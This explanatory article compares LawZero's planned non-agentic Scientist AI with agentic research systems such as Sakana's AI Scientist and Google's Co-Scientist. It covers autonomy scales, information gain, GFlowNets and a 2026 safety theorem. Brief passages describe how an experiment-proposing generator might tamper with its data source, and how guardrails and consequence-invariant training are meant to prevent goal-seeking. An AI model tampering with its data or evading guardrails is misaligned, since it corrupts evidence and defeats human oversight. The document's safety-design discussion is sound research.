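# Non-agentic Scientist AI compared with the agentic AI-scientist systems of 2024–2025

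## What is being compared, and what counts as autonomy

Since 2024 several companies and nonprofits have built software that carries out parts of scientific research. Different systems read papers, propose hypotheses, write and run code, analyse data or draft the finished article. Most consist of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and ordinary code that repeatedly gives it the next task. Their makers usually call them "agentic", which suggests that they act on their own towards a goal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and one of the founders of modern deep learning, wants instead to build a system named Scientist AI that would predict and explain but pursue no goals. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, argues that Scientist AI could speed up research without the dangers of agents.

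Whether that is plausible depends largely on how the existing systems got their results. A system that never acts would have missed those results if they came from acting without waiting for people, but it might still have got them if they came from a good model, a lot of computing and experts who picked the right suggestion.

### A design and several running systems

In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a system that would generate theories to explain data and estimate how probable a given statement is, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They claimed that researchers could use such probabilities to design experiments, "obviating the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery". LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

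Scientist AI is still a design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes the work as under way, with much left to do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, presents a formal safety argument. It gives requirements for one central step, preparing the training text, but not yet an algorithm. That September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany to develop the system.

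The agentic systems already run. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist in August 2024. Given a topic in machine learning, it produces an idea, programs and runs the experiments, and writes the paper. A 2026 article in *Nature* covers both versions. Google's Co-Scientist, from February 2025, works on the early part of research, using several programs based on the Gemini 2.0 model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses for a human scientist. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, searches the literature, proposes experiments for biologists to run and analyses the resulting data. *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin in May 2026.

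In self-driving laboratories, software selects physical experiments, robots carry them out and the results determine the next round. These laboratories predate language models. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts the robot Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Adam was studying yeast genes in the 2000s, using formal logic and laboratory robotics.

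Because only the agentic systems have produced results, the question is what the non-agentic design could have done. For a given finding, this means working out which steps could have come from a system that only estimates probabilities and offers explanations, and who would have had to do the rest. The comparison can favor the non-agentic design unfairly, because a running system's invented references and failed runs are visible, while a design on paper has no record of errors. Equally, LawZero's lack of discoveries so far is not evidence that a non-agentic system could not contribute to them.

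The names are confusingly alike:

- Scientist AI is LawZero's proposed non-agentic system. Its core is "not really a scientist either", as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* puts it, but something closer to a network of theories that a person can query.
- The AI Scientist is Sakana AI's system for machine-learning papers.
- Co-Scientist is Google's system for hypotheses.
- Coscientist, without the hyphen, is an unrelated chemistry system from 2023 that connected language models to web search, code and laboratory equipment.
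- "AI Scientist" without "The" is also a general term. King reserves it for machines that join up most of the scientific process, and does not think that a program which writes a research paper necessarily qualifies.

### The working parts

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Doing this well requires a lot of knowledge about the world, which is why the same network can answer questions and write code. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely.

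A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly, passes results from one call to the next and gives the model tools. Tool use means the model's output triggers another program, such as a literature search, a statistics package or a laboratory robot, and the result goes back to the model. Test-time compute is the computing done while the system works on a question, rather than during training.

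Suppose a chemist wants a better catalyst. The scaffold prompts the model for 50 candidates, fetches papers on each, prompts the model again to criticize each one, and prints the best five. With 5,000 candidates, the program would use roughly a hundred times the test-time compute but otherwise work the same way. The chemist picks one of the five, orders the materials and runs the reaction.

Research is a cycle of posing a question, forming a hypothesis, choosing an experiment, running it, analyzing the results, and choosing what to report or try next. The catalyst program covers only the hypothesis stage. This is easy to forget if the reaction works and the headline reads "AI discovers catalyst".

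### Two meanings of "agentic"

LawZero defines agency by three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Fornasiere, Richardson and their co-authors explain the pillars mostly through examples.

Affordances are the actions open to a system and its freedom to choose among them. A weighing scale can only display a weight. A chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. As an extreme case of limited affordances, Bengio and colleagues (2025) described a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

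Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A two-class image classifier is not goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it gains a simple preference if its developers make one class count double in training.

Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning: acquiring knowledge and using it well.

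On this account, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars. LawZero's safety argument is that removing any one pillar removes much of the danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and very narrow affordances, since its output is supposed to be the single best estimate of a probability, which leaves it nothing to choose. The pillars are a theory of what makes AI dangerous and were not made to measure its usefulness in a laboratory. A system could score low on agency and still contribute most of a discovery, or score high and contribute nothing.

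Product descriptions use "agent" much more loosely. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the Co-Scientist and Robin papers, attributes to both systems "multiple autonomous, specialized AI agents". It also reports that both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. These statements are compatible because "agent" here means a component. The agents are often copies of the same model with different prompts, such as one to propose, another to criticise and a third to rank. The scaffold calls each copy, gets text back and moves on to the next step. A company could sell the catalyst program above as a team of three AI agents without changing its code.

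Computer scientists define agentic systems more strictly. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes them as systems that persist over long periods, pursue objectives and decide when to act, whereas ordinary software only responds to requests. A program that starts when a scientist types a question and stops after printing a list doesn't decide when to act, so it doesn't meet this definition, however many "agents" it contains.

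A system can therefore be agentic in one sense and barely so in the other. The catalyst program has a team of agents but can only print text. A single model with no team would rank high on all three of LawZero's pillars if it had instructions to raise a company's sales and access to the company's email, code and bank account. A self-driving laboratory may run for days with nobody present, yet optimize one number that its operators chose, within a set of experiments they fixed beforehand, and have no knowledge outside its domain.

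LawZero's own plans also combine non-agentic and agentic parts. Bengio, Richardson and their co-authors distinguish implicit agency, which a model picks up in training without anyone specifying it, from explicit agency, which programmers write into scaffold code that others can inspect. They object to implicit agency but allow explicit agency under a guardrail that withholds an output if the estimated harm is too high. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate, auditable code does any searching or tool use the wider system needs. The group is also currently researching agentic extensions. A careless or malicious user could go further and build an agent out of the predictor by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answer.

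When judging scientific results, it is best to distinguish autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out its next step without a person's decision. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) draws a similar distinction, with separate dimensions for how independently a system operates, how rigidly it holds its preferences, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles; only the first is autonomy in this sense.

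### Reinforcement learning is a separate matter

A model trained only to reproduce the distribution of human text has no goal as a predictor, but reinforcement learning can give it one. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces implicit agency to both imitation and reinforcement learning, since the text a model learns to imitate comes from people with goals. This agency arises before any scientist uses the model, and it does not depend on how much freedom the finished system has in use.

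Co-Scientist runs on Gemini 2.0, and Robin runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. All three are commercial models trained partly with reinforcement learning, so a biologist who approves every step is still working with a model shaped by that training.

This limits what evidence about autonomy can prove. If Co-Scientist did equally well in a trial where a person decided every step, that would show that autonomy had added little, but not that LawZero's predictor could have come up with the same hypotheses. This is because LawZero rules out training that rewards a model for the consequences of its outputs, and nobody knows how much of present models' ability to reason about science depends on that kind of training.

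### What else could explain a result

When a system produces a finding, at least seven features could account for it:

- the trained model, with its knowledge and whatever reinforcement learning added;
- test-time compute;
- search and selection, meaning that the system generates many candidates and discards most of them;
- access to literature, databases and other tools;
- feedback from executed experiments, so that one result shapes the next attempt;
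- autonomy;
- human expertise, which includes choosing a promising question, supplying unpublished data, rejecting bad suggestions and doing the laboratory work.

These features tend to occur together. A system that runs unattended overnight also uses more compute, tries more candidates and gets more results than one that stops for approval every ten minutes. If it does better, autonomy may have helped only by making room for the extra compute, candidates and results, and a scaffold that runs a fixed list of jobs overnight might have done as well.

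Comparisons that change one feature at a time are far more informative than a success story. Sakana AI made one such comparison by swapping the underlying model, and its automated reviewer rated the papers from newer models higher. An ablation applies the same principle by removing one part of a system to see what that part contributed.

Developers can also vary a system's autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats as a design decision separate from capability. SAGA, the discovery system presented in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025), has three modes. In co-pilot mode, scientists accept or revise both the proposed objectives and the analysis in every round. In semi-pilot mode they review only the analysis, and in autopilot nobody intervenes. Comparing these modes does not cleanly isolate the effect of autonomy, because scientists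 who review the system's work both slow it down and contribute expertise. A clean test would need a reviewer who approves everything, to measure the effect of the delay alone, and another who uses judgement.

### Scales of autonomy

King offers the most usable published scale for science. It runs from 0 to 5 and gives the human role at each level.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
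|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Calculations and searches on request | Everything else |
| 1: task | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow | Several linked tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and carry information across, repeatedly |
| 3: closed loop | Selects, runs and analyses experiments within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
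| 4: research programme | Forms its own sub-questions and pursues them in a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

The levels measure only how much people intervene. King wants capability, reliability, scientific significance and several other properties reported separately. He points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work.

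Even with good definitions, people classify the same system very differently. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) lists Co-Scientist and Robin under its highest level, "full agentic discovery", in which an AI conducts the entire cycle independently. It formalises that level as a system choosing actions to maximise the expected information it will gain about its hypotheses, summed over an endless series of steps, with later gains counting for less. King's table puts both systems under human-in-the-loop or semi-automated execution, with no fully automated way to run physical experiments, which fits level 2. King's classification is better, because the survey's example for Robin is that it independently proposed a new use for an existing drug, and a proposal is one stage of the cycle.

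Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, had the same difficulty when coding 24 runnable systems. A second person independently coded ten of them, and the two coders agreed on the autonomy level for only half. The second coder had only the abstracts, so agreement might be higher with a careful reading of the full papers. But the same two people agreed in nine cases out of ten on which materials the developers had released, again with the second working from abstracts, so autonomy seems harder to label.

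Their remedy is to split it into five questions. Who selects the problem or the next action? Who decides whether a result is new, valid and well enough supported? Does the system run experiments without approval at each step? Does it revise its hypotheses based on results? Do the developers disclose the records and the human interventions? They also distinguish mechanical loops, in which the system's own score triggers the next round, from validated loops, in which an outside measurement or independent checker triggers it. Nine of the 24 systems feed results back into the next step. Seven of those loops are mechanical, including The AI Scientist's. The only evidence for another is its developers' own account. The only validated loop belongs to CAMEO, a materials platform from 2020 with no language model. People are involved at some disclosed point in 21 of the 24 systems.

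### The order of judgement and the who-did-what record

A single level hides too much, then. A fairer judgement of any one result takes four steps, in this order:

1. Work out what a non-agentic predictor could supply at each stage of the research cycle, and what it would leave to a person or to plain code.
2. Establish what the system achieved and who did each stage.
3. Look for controlled comparisons that change one of the seven features and leave the others alone.
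4. Find the points at which waiting for a person would have changed the outcome, and not merely the time it took.

The second step needs a who-did-what record, a table with one row for each stage. It starts out empty:

| Stage | What to find out | System | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Who picked the problem and set its limits? | | |
| Hypothesis | Who proposed the idea, and who picked it out from the rest? | | |
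| Choice of experiment | Who chose the test, the controls and the materials? | | |
| Execution | Who ran the code or did the laboratory work? | | |
| Analysis | Who processed the data, and who judged what they meant? | | |
| What to report or try next | Who decided to repeat, change course, stop or publish? | | |

A stage belongs in the system's column only if the system selected the action. If a person wrote the protocol and a robot followed it, the person chose the experiment and the machine executed it. Many stages will need an entry in both columns, but "both" is too vague to be useful. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five user roles that make these entries more specific: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver who accepts the top suggestion contributes much less than a collaborator who rewrites it.

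Selection needs the most care because accounts of successes tend to leave it out. If a system proposes thirty drugs, a specialist picks three, and one works, the hypothesis row should have separate entries for the system and the specialist, and should note that the system proposed thirty drugs.

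## How a non-agentic Scientist AI would do research

LawZero's design, proposed by Bengio and colleagues in 2025, has one part that explains the world and another that answers questions about it. The first, a world model, takes in observations and generates causal theories (statements of what causes what) with a probability for each. The second, an inference machine, is a neural network that takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns P(Y | X), the probability that Y is right given X. A chemist looking for a good catalyst would have to name a candidate, entering the reaction conditions and the claim "catalyst 17 gives a yield above 80%", and would get back a number such as 0.35.

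### From data to probabilities

The probability of each theory comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the theory given the data. The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicted the data. The second is the prior, the theory's probability before any data, which here halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable and has to predict the data that much better to reach the same posterior.

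To answer a question, the system averages over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a theory with 70% of the weight gives catalyst 17 a 0.2 chance of a high yield, and the only other theory, with 30%, gives it 0.7. The Scientist AI averages the two predictions by weight, which gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35. A system that used only the leading theory would give 0.2, and the chemist might drop a catalyst worth trying.

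With realistic numbers of theories, nobody can compute this sum exactly, so the inference machine would learn to approximate it. Much of its training data would be synthetic, generated from the world model's theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. Playing well takes a large neural network, but that network can train on any number of games generated from the rules. They hope science works the same way, so that a modest amount of real data would be enough to determine the theories and computing power could be used to work out their consequences. Limited computing power would also affect which theories the system relies on. Quantum mechanics describes large molecules in principle, but the calculations become unmanageable, so the system would give more weight to the cruder approximations of chemistry there.

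Two restrictions are meant to keep the system from becoming an agent. First, it has no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same answer. Second, its training objective never depends on what happens in the world after someone uses an answer. Training compares the network's outputs with the probabilities that a fixed dataset and prior imply, and adjusts only the network's internal parameters. If a laboratory runs an experiment because of a prediction and the experiment succeeds, the system gets no reward.

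### The research loop

Bengio and colleagues describe research with such a system as a loop. The world model turns the existing data into a distribution over theories. Another network proposes experiments whose results would help tell the theories apart. People carry out or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the dataset, and the world model updates the probabilities of the theories.

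An experiment is useful here to the extent that it can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. The standard measure is information gain. For an experiment e with possible outcomes o, and theories T, it is

IG(e) = H(T) − Σ P(o | e) × H(T | o, e)

where H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0.

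Suppose a drug slows the growth of tumour cells, and there are two theories about why. Either it blocks a certain enzyme or it damages DNA, and each theory has a probability of 50%. Experiment A measures the enzyme's activity and comes out positive with probability 0.9 under the enzyme theory and 0.1 under the DNA theory. Experiment B tests the drug on a related cell line, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

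A positive result from experiment A raises the probability of the enzyme theory from 50% to 90%, because 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. A negative result lowers it to 10%. Either result reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, an information gain of 0.53 bits. Experiment B can only move the probability to 60% or 40%, which reduces the entropy to 0.97 bits, a gain of 0.03 bits.

If A comes out positive, running it again would gain only 0.21 bits on average, assuming its errors are independent between runs. A second positive would raise the enzyme theory to almost 99%, and a negative would return it to 50%. Running B instead would gain 0.01 bits on average.

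Cost can change which experiment the program should choose. If A costs $10,000 and B costs $500, the first run of A gains 0.053 bits per $1,000 and the first run of B gains 0.058. A program that ranked experiments by information per dollar would pick B. But each further run of B gains less, and matching a single run of A takes about 28 runs of B, which would cost $14,000. So the program would need to plan more than one experiment ahead, or a biologist would have to notice the problem. Someone must also supply the costs and decide how much the answer is worth, since information gain measures neither.

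A real laboratory could choose from millions of experiments, too many to compare one by one, so Bengio and colleagues propose using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object piece by piece, such as a molecule one fragment at a time or an experiment one setting at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score. The name comes from picturing probability as water flowing from an empty starting point through half-built objects to finished ones. Training balances the flow into and out of every half-built object and makes the amount reaching each finished one match its score. If three candidates score 8, 8 and 4, the network proposes them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, whereas a system that maximizes the score might only ever return one of the first two. With information gain as the score, the GFlowNet would propose experiment A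 about 95% of the time. Variety is valuable because the scores are estimates, and the top candidate may rank first because of an error.

Another network would learn to estimate the score from simulated trials. In each trial, a program picks an experiment, draws a theory from the current distribution, and draws an outcome according to the probabilities that theory predicts. It then divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its average probability across theories, and takes the logarithm. For experiment A under the enzyme theory, a positive result gives log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 and a negative one gives log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these average 0.53, the same information gain as before.

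GFlowNets are closely related to reinforcement learning, since both train a network on a score. But a GFlowNet spreads its proposals over all the good candidates, and in Scientist AI the score comes from the system's own theories rather than from laboratory results. Still, a generator that favours informative experiments has something like a narrow goal. Bengio and colleagues recognize that it might therefore propose tampering with the source of the data instead of testing a theory. They would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and have Scientist AI also act as a guardrail that screens proposals for danger.

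### What changed in 2026

LawZero's July 2026 paper focuses on the part that estimates probabilities, now called the Predictor, and on how to train it safely.

The main addition proposed by Bengio and colleagues (2026) is contextualization, which would convert every source before training to keep the network from picking up human writers' mistakes and goals. Direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven theorems enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, a paper reporting that compound C blocks an enzyme becomes "these authors wrote in this journal in 2019 that compound C blocks the enzyme". The system treats the claim itself as unknown and estimates the probability that it is true.

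Treating published claims as observations to explain, rather than as facts, could suit science well, since published findings often fail to hold up. For example, if compound C does block an enzyme as a paper reports, that explains the paper, a successful replication and a later measurement together. Otherwise, each of them needs its own explanation, which makes the theory longer and less probable. Textbook theories also compete with their rivals on how well they fit the observations.

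A second network, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that bear on a query. For a query about the chance that a drug shrinks a tumour, it might suggest "the drug reaches the tumour" and "the tumour depends on the enzyme". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, repeats this for several sets of suggestions, and averages the results. The Explainer does not determine which statements are true, and the researcher can read its suggestions as an explanation of the answer. When a query involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the statements. This trains the Predictor to judge facts even in fields where the training data contain little but people's assertions.

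The 2025 rule about real-world outcomes became a formal property, consequence invariance. If two futures that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, training must still treat the Predictor the same way, so training cannot favour one future over the other. In one example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and announcing a prediction changes the odds of each step. To steer the number to +5, a Predictor's announcements would have to push it up from below and down from above. Because up and down are mirror images in this setup, an invariant Predictor would have to pull just as hard towards −5. However, the property still allows a pull towards zero, which is symmetrical. Its proponents also acknowledge that invariance is hard to check from a system's behaviour alone.

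When a Scientist AI suggests an experiment, the result can affect its training only as an ordinary observation added to the dataset for a later training run. Until then, somebody has to include the result in the conditions of each new query, or write code that does so.

A scaffold of inspectable code holds any agency the wider system needs. Its guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if an answer is released with the chance if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise that chance by a set threshold or more, the guardrail withholds it.

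Combining the 2025 loop with the 2026 components gives this who-did-what record for a system that nobody has yet built:

| Stage | Predictor and Explainer | Scaffold code | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Estimate the chance that a line of work succeeds, if asked | Nothing | Picks the problem and sets its limits |
| Hypothesis | Suggest theories and give each a probability | Collects and sorts them | Adds missing theories, rejects ill-posed ones |
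| Choice of experiment | Give the probability of each outcome under each theory | Proposes experiments by information gain and cost, applies the guardrail | Defines the possible experiments and their costs, approves one |
| Execution | Nothing | Runs simulations | Does the laboratory work |
| Analysis | Revise the probabilities of the theories | Processes the measurements | Checks that the measurement worked |
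| What to report or try next | Estimate what another experiment would add | Stops at a preset level of certainty | Publishes, repeats or changes course |

In theory, the system could do much of the thinking involved in forming hypotheses, choosing experiments and analyzing results. It would not do the lab work, and it would depend on people for the list of experiments to choose from.

### What the safety theorem covers

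The theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by training error, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share. Then, at every step of training,

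P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If at most one in a billion were dangerous before training, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the risk would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented because nobody has measured either quantity for a real network.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The paper rightly stresses that this is only an illustration, because errors in a neural network are rarely independent, and one wrong belief about psychology could cause thousands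 of them. The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

The theorem does not cover honest error, which is the most important exclusion for a laboratory. For example, a Predictor might give a toxic dose a low probability of harm because the data were thin. The theorem also excludes deliberate misuse, queries designed to trick the system, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. It assumes that the ideal probabilities would themselves make a safe guardrail, but even a perfect Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no hint of it.

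The paper argues separately that the Predictor would become accurate as data and computing power grow without limit. It does not estimate how well a Predictor of affordable size would do in biology or chemistry.

### What exists so far

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed theoretical and explanatory papers and one set of experiments, which tested whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The page listed no trained Scientist AI and no scientific findings made with one. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Their first use will be as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, and a research tool will come later.

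LawZero is now receiving money and computing resources on a larger scale. It had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In February 2026 Canada and Germany named its work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). In July the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. The two governments' funding, announced in September, will pay for a Berlin office and for computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C (*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

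LawZero's statements about science are all forecasts. When it received a grant from the Gates Foundation, LawZero (2025) said that Scientist AI would help with scientific research and drug discovery. In July 2026, LawZero said it expected the system to speed up research in fields from medicine to climate change by generating hypotheses and reasoning about probabilities. LawZero did not provide a measured speed-up with either statement.

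### The nearest working relatives

No prototype exists, so the best evidence comes from existing tools that share part of the design. Bengio and colleagues point to protein folding as the best-known case of scientific progress without agents. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020, its second version was tested blind on structures that laboratories had determined but not published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of most atoms, against 2.8 for the next-best method. A public database now holds more than 200 million AlphaFold predictions, and two of the system's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A 2024 version also predicts the structures of proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. By late 2025, more than three million researchers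 had used AlphaFold, according to DeepMind.

AlphaFold does not choose experiments or pursue a research goal, yet it has probably done more for biology than any agentic system so far. This is strong evidence that a predictor can be useful without acting, but weak evidence for LawZero's method, because AlphaFold learned directly from some 170,000 measured structures and does not generate explicit causal theories. It also solves one well-defined kind of problem, for which biologists had spent decades collecting data.

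A 2023 search for antibiotics shows how people and a predictor can divide the work. Researchers at McMaster University and MIT tested about 7,500 compounds on *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that often resists treatment in hospitals, and trained a neural network on the results. The network then scored 6,680 other compounds in under two hours. The researchers picked 240 to test, favouring structures unlike those of existing antibiotics. Nine worked, including a potent compound they named abaucin. The network saved months of screening, but people chose the target, collected the data, made the final selection and did all the laboratory work.

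The closest precedent for choosing experiments is Bayesian experimental design, the source of the information-gain formula. In 2004 King's group had a robot work out the functions of yeast genes by choosing the experiments expected to eliminate wrong hypotheses at the lowest cost. Always picking the cheapest experiment cost three times as much for the same result, and picking at random cost a hundred times as much. A related method, Bayesian optimization, looks for the best outcome instead of the best explanation. In 2021 a Princeton-led team compared it with 50 chemists and engineers on a reaction with 1,728 possible sets of conditions. The people made better first choices, but the program overtook their average after three batches of five experiments. Both systems chose from a short list of options that people had written beforehand, which makes the calculation far easier than in open-ended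 research.

GFlowNets have a shorter record. In the 2021 work that introduced them, a GFlowNet searched a space of about 10¹⁶ possible molecules for ones that might bind to a particular enzyme. It found a wider variety of high-scoring molecules than a standard reinforcement-learning method. The scores came from a second network trained on 300,000 simulated bindings, so the experiment tested how well the GFlowNet searched, not whether the molecules would bind in reality.

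In 2022 Bengio's group used a GFlowNet to sample diagrams of cause and effect in proportion to their posterior probability, a task much closer to the world model's. Five variables allow 29,281 possible diagrams, few enough that the group could calculate every probability exactly and confirm that the network's approximation was close. The group also applied the method to data on 11 proteins. Scientist AI would need to do the same for theories in ordinary language about any subject. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the method has so far handled only short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than leading AI models, and that nobody has shown how to scale it up.

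### Can it be built?

One technical objection is that a system that only reads a fixed dataset might never learn what causes what. If two things are correlated, either may cause the other, or a third may cause both, and more data of the same kind will not settle which. Researchers usually have to intervene, for example by giving a drug to some patients and not to others. LawZero's loop answers much of this objection because people run experiments and add the results to the data. The literature also reports the outcomes of many past interventions. But the system would depend on whoever runs the experiments, and in a field with few experiments its theories would stay uncertain however much computing power it had.

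The system may also fail to find the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where the only way to rule out a higher peak elsewhere is to visit every spot. Their remedy is to start with all the theories that scientists have already proposed. This would keep the system from overlooking known theories, but discovery often requires a new one. The averaging meant to prevent overconfidence also works only across theories that the system has found. If the drug in the earlier example starves the tumour cells of iron and the system has not found that theory, experiment A will still appear to gain 0.53 bits, and may leave the system 90% sure of a wrong explanation.

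LawZero has no finished method yet for contextualization, in which a program must decide whether each sentence in billions of documents reports a measurement or merely a claim. A published measurement is usually both. Bengio and colleagues would treat doubtful cases as claims. That is cautious, but it leaves few plain facts outside mathematics, computing and raw data, so the Predictor might never learn the difference between a medical statement being true and being widely believed. They reply that the Predictor can learn this because the Explainer has to consider whether every claim is true, and that a single underlying fact usually explains many claims better than separate motives for making them. They treat this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether answers stay the same when a query is reworded, and differ when it is about what is true instead of what people say.

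A network may also contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. The Explainer helps bring out the knowledge that the network can put into words, because the stated reasons must be consistent with each other and contribute to the prediction. The paper acknowledges that knowledge the network cannot verbalize remains out of reach. For a scientist, this would more often mean a missed discovery than a danger.

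The full design may also be less capable, because it forgoes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and cannot start from a pre-trained language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that no ability need be lost, because contextualized text contains everything the original did, and a good enough Predictor could in principle reproduce a language model's predictions from the same data and computing. They have not tested this, and their argument compares the Predictor only with a model that has learned to continue text, which is not what Google or FutureHouse use. They suggest a cheaper first experiment, which is to train an existing language model further on contextualized data with the new objective and see whether its reasoning becomes more accurate. A good result would support the training method, but the model would still have habits learned from imitating humans, which the full design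 is supposed to avoid.

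## Google's Co-Scientist: its results and the part people played

Google DeepMind (2026) argues that finding the right hypothesis has become a significant bottleneck in research, which Co-Scientist is meant to ease. The *Nature* paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), replaces a 2025 preprint and reports tests on three problems: finding drugs for leukaemia, finding drug targets for liver fibrosis, and explaining how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria.

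### How the system works

A scientist types in a research goal, which can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers attached. Gemini turns the goal into a plan with criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, hypotheses should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. A scaffold then runs seven "agents".

One of the leukaemia proposals was KIRA6, an experimental compound that blocks IRE1α. This protein helps cells cope when newly made proteins misfold. The hypothesis was that leukaemia cells make protein so fast that they would die without this help.

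1. The Supervisor keeps a queue of tasks and sends each one to another agent.
2. Generation writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web and summarises papers, simulates debates between experts, and looks for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.
3. Reflection reviews each hypothesis. A quick check without web search removes the obviously flawed ones. A fuller review uses the literature, and another breaks the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks them one by one. Reflection gave the KIRA6 proposal 4 out of 5 and rated its novelty as moderate, because other researchers had already targeted IRE1α in leukaemia with different compounds.
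4. Ranking compares hypotheses in pairs and keeps a league table.
5. Proximity measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and to match like with like.
6. Evolution writes new hypotheses from the leading ones by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps from the literature. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot displace a good idea. The KIRA6 text mentions feedback on a "previous version", so it is probably one of these revisions.
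7. Meta-review summarises the criticisms that keep coming up, and the scaffold adds the summary to the other agents' prompts. Suppose most reviews of drugs for a brain disease ask whether the drug can get from the blood into the brain. With the summary in the prompt, later reviews should all ask it. At the end of the run, Meta-review also writes an overview for the scientist.

The system stores its hypotheses, reviews and ratings in a shared memory. Gemini's parameters do not change, so anything the system "learns" during a run is text in its memory and prompts.

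The Supervisor is more like a task scheduler than a manager. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) give its logic in pseudocode in the manuscript version, which has the same title and includes the supplementary notes. Each new hypothesis is reviewed and then enters the tournament. When the queue is empty, the program runs more matches, and if the hypotheses have stopped improving, it calls Evolution. It stops at a preset number of hypotheses or matches. The full system also gives more work to the methods that have been producing better hypotheses.

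### The Elo tournament

The league table uses Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a match:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

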